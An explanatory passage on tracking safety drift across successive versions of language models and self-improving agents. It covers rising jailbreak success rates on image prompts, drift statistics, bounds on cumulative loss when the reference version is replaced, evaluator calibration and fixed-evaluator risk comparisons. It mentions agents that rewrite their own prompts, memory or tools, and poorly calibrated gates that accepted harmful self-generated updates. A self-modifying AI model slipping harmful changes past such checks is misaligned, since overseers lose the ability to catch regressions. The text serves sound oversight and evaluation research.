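All these rules depend on the number the developer puts into them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families by how often harmful prompts succeeded. For the GPT models, the success rate rose by 18 percent on prompts that included images but fell by 4 percent on text-only prompts, so a developer who tracked only text would have recorded an improvement.

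The results for other families show why a limit on change should be paired with a minimum safety level. The success rate for the Pixtral models fell by 7 percent, so they would pass any rule against a decline in safety, yet they remained the riskiest family. The Claude models' responses remained the least harmful on average even as the success rate rose by 10 percent. A rule based only on which family was safest would have missed that rise.

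Combining several measures into one score can hide a decline too. Kaplan found a change in disposition that an overall score would have missed, because the change affected only some of the tendencies tested.

A coarse measure may miss the movement entirely. The drift statistic that Abbas and colleagues propose is the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person. They note that it can't detect a change in an answer's content if the outcome type stays the same. For the speed controller, with "within the limit" and "over the limit" as the two outcomes, the statistic is zero for the first ten updates. Abbas and colleagues recommend pairing it with task-specific scores and adding new tests to the fixed set after each update.

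### Replacing the reference version

Researchers studying self-improving AI have recently begun to propose rules for evidence that must last through many versions. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the most developed rule for replacing an old reference. The proposal covers agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. Each new version must improve on the current one in some chosen respect, and no protected ability may fall more than ε below a fixed reference version.

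To replace the reference, the developer first runs a "bridge test" between the old reference and the new one, with its own permitted loss ρ. After K replacements,

total loss since the first reference ≤ ε + ρ1 + ρ2 + … + ρK

With ε and every ρ at 3 points, two replacements allow a total loss of 9 points, as in the three successive FDA plans. The formula gives this total before any loss occurs, but doesn't limit it. A developer could limit it by halving the permitted loss with each replacement. Allowances of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on never add up to more than 6 points. Another option is to set every ρ to zero, so that a new reference must be shown to be at least as good as the old one. The total loss then stays within ε, but a replacement that only equals the old reference would almost never pass.

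Lonkar's tests also correct for an evaluator that overrates new versions, by comparing its scores with those from a more trusted procedure. With two metrics and an overall error allowance of 5 percent, the planning formulas give sample sizes of about 62,000 test cases and 250,000 calibration cases per metric. With samples this large, a first candidate that clears its threshold by 5 points will almost always pass. The tenth candidate needs nearly twice as many cases. The formulas are deliberately cautious, so smaller samples might be enough.

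In Lonkar's simulation, good candidates cleared the threshold by 20 points. With an accurate evaluator, 53 percent of them were accepted using 5,000 cases of each kind, and all of them were accepted using 20,000. When the evaluator overrated candidates by 25 points, a gate without calibration accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the calibrated gate accepted none. This is good evidence for calibration, but the simulation doesn't test the limit on cumulative decline because the simulated updates left the protected ability unchanged.

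### Keeping evidence comparable across generations

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend measuring the change in risk at each update with the same evaluator and environment for both versions:

change in risk = r(new version; J*, E*) − r(old version; J*, E*)

Here r is the measured risk, J* is the fixed evaluator, and E* is the fixed environment. When developers have to improve the evaluator, they can score saved model versions with both the old and new evaluators to separate changes in the model from changes in the judging. Gong and colleagues also recommend tracking risk across the whole sequence of versions and tracing it into other systems that reuse a model's data or skills.

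They propose another measurement that could show why a margin is falling. It is the average risk of the candidates the developer selects minus the average risk of all candidates. If two candidates act harmfully 10 and 30 percent of the time and the developer always picks the second, selection adds 10 percentage points to the average of 20 percent. For the speed controller, a record of rejected candidates would show whether training kept producing faster versions or people kept choosing them. Gong and colleagues describe it as an open problem to determine which safety properties survive a long series of different updates, each verified separately.

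*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests recording which checks developers ran on which component versions, and marking the results as stale when a component changes. It also recommends carrying the same regression tests from one generation to the next, since a new version can improve overall but fail cases that the old version handled correctly. The paper bases its requirements on a review of past failures, and testing them over several generations remains an open problem.

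*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how to update a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) as the system changes. Its pattern combines comparisons between new and earlier versions with statistical measures that trigger an alert at set thresholds. If each new version is always compared with the one just before it, only the alerts would catch slow movement.

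*Who Improves the Robot?* points out that repeating every check after every update can exceed the budget for physical trials and can itself cause harm. It suggests reusing recorded evidence whose assumptions still hold and running new trials only where an update has invalidated those assumptions. It also counts the risk from rejected candidates, because a robot can injure someone during a trial of a policy that never passes. A strict rule that rejects more candidates could therefore increase risk during development while reducing it after release.
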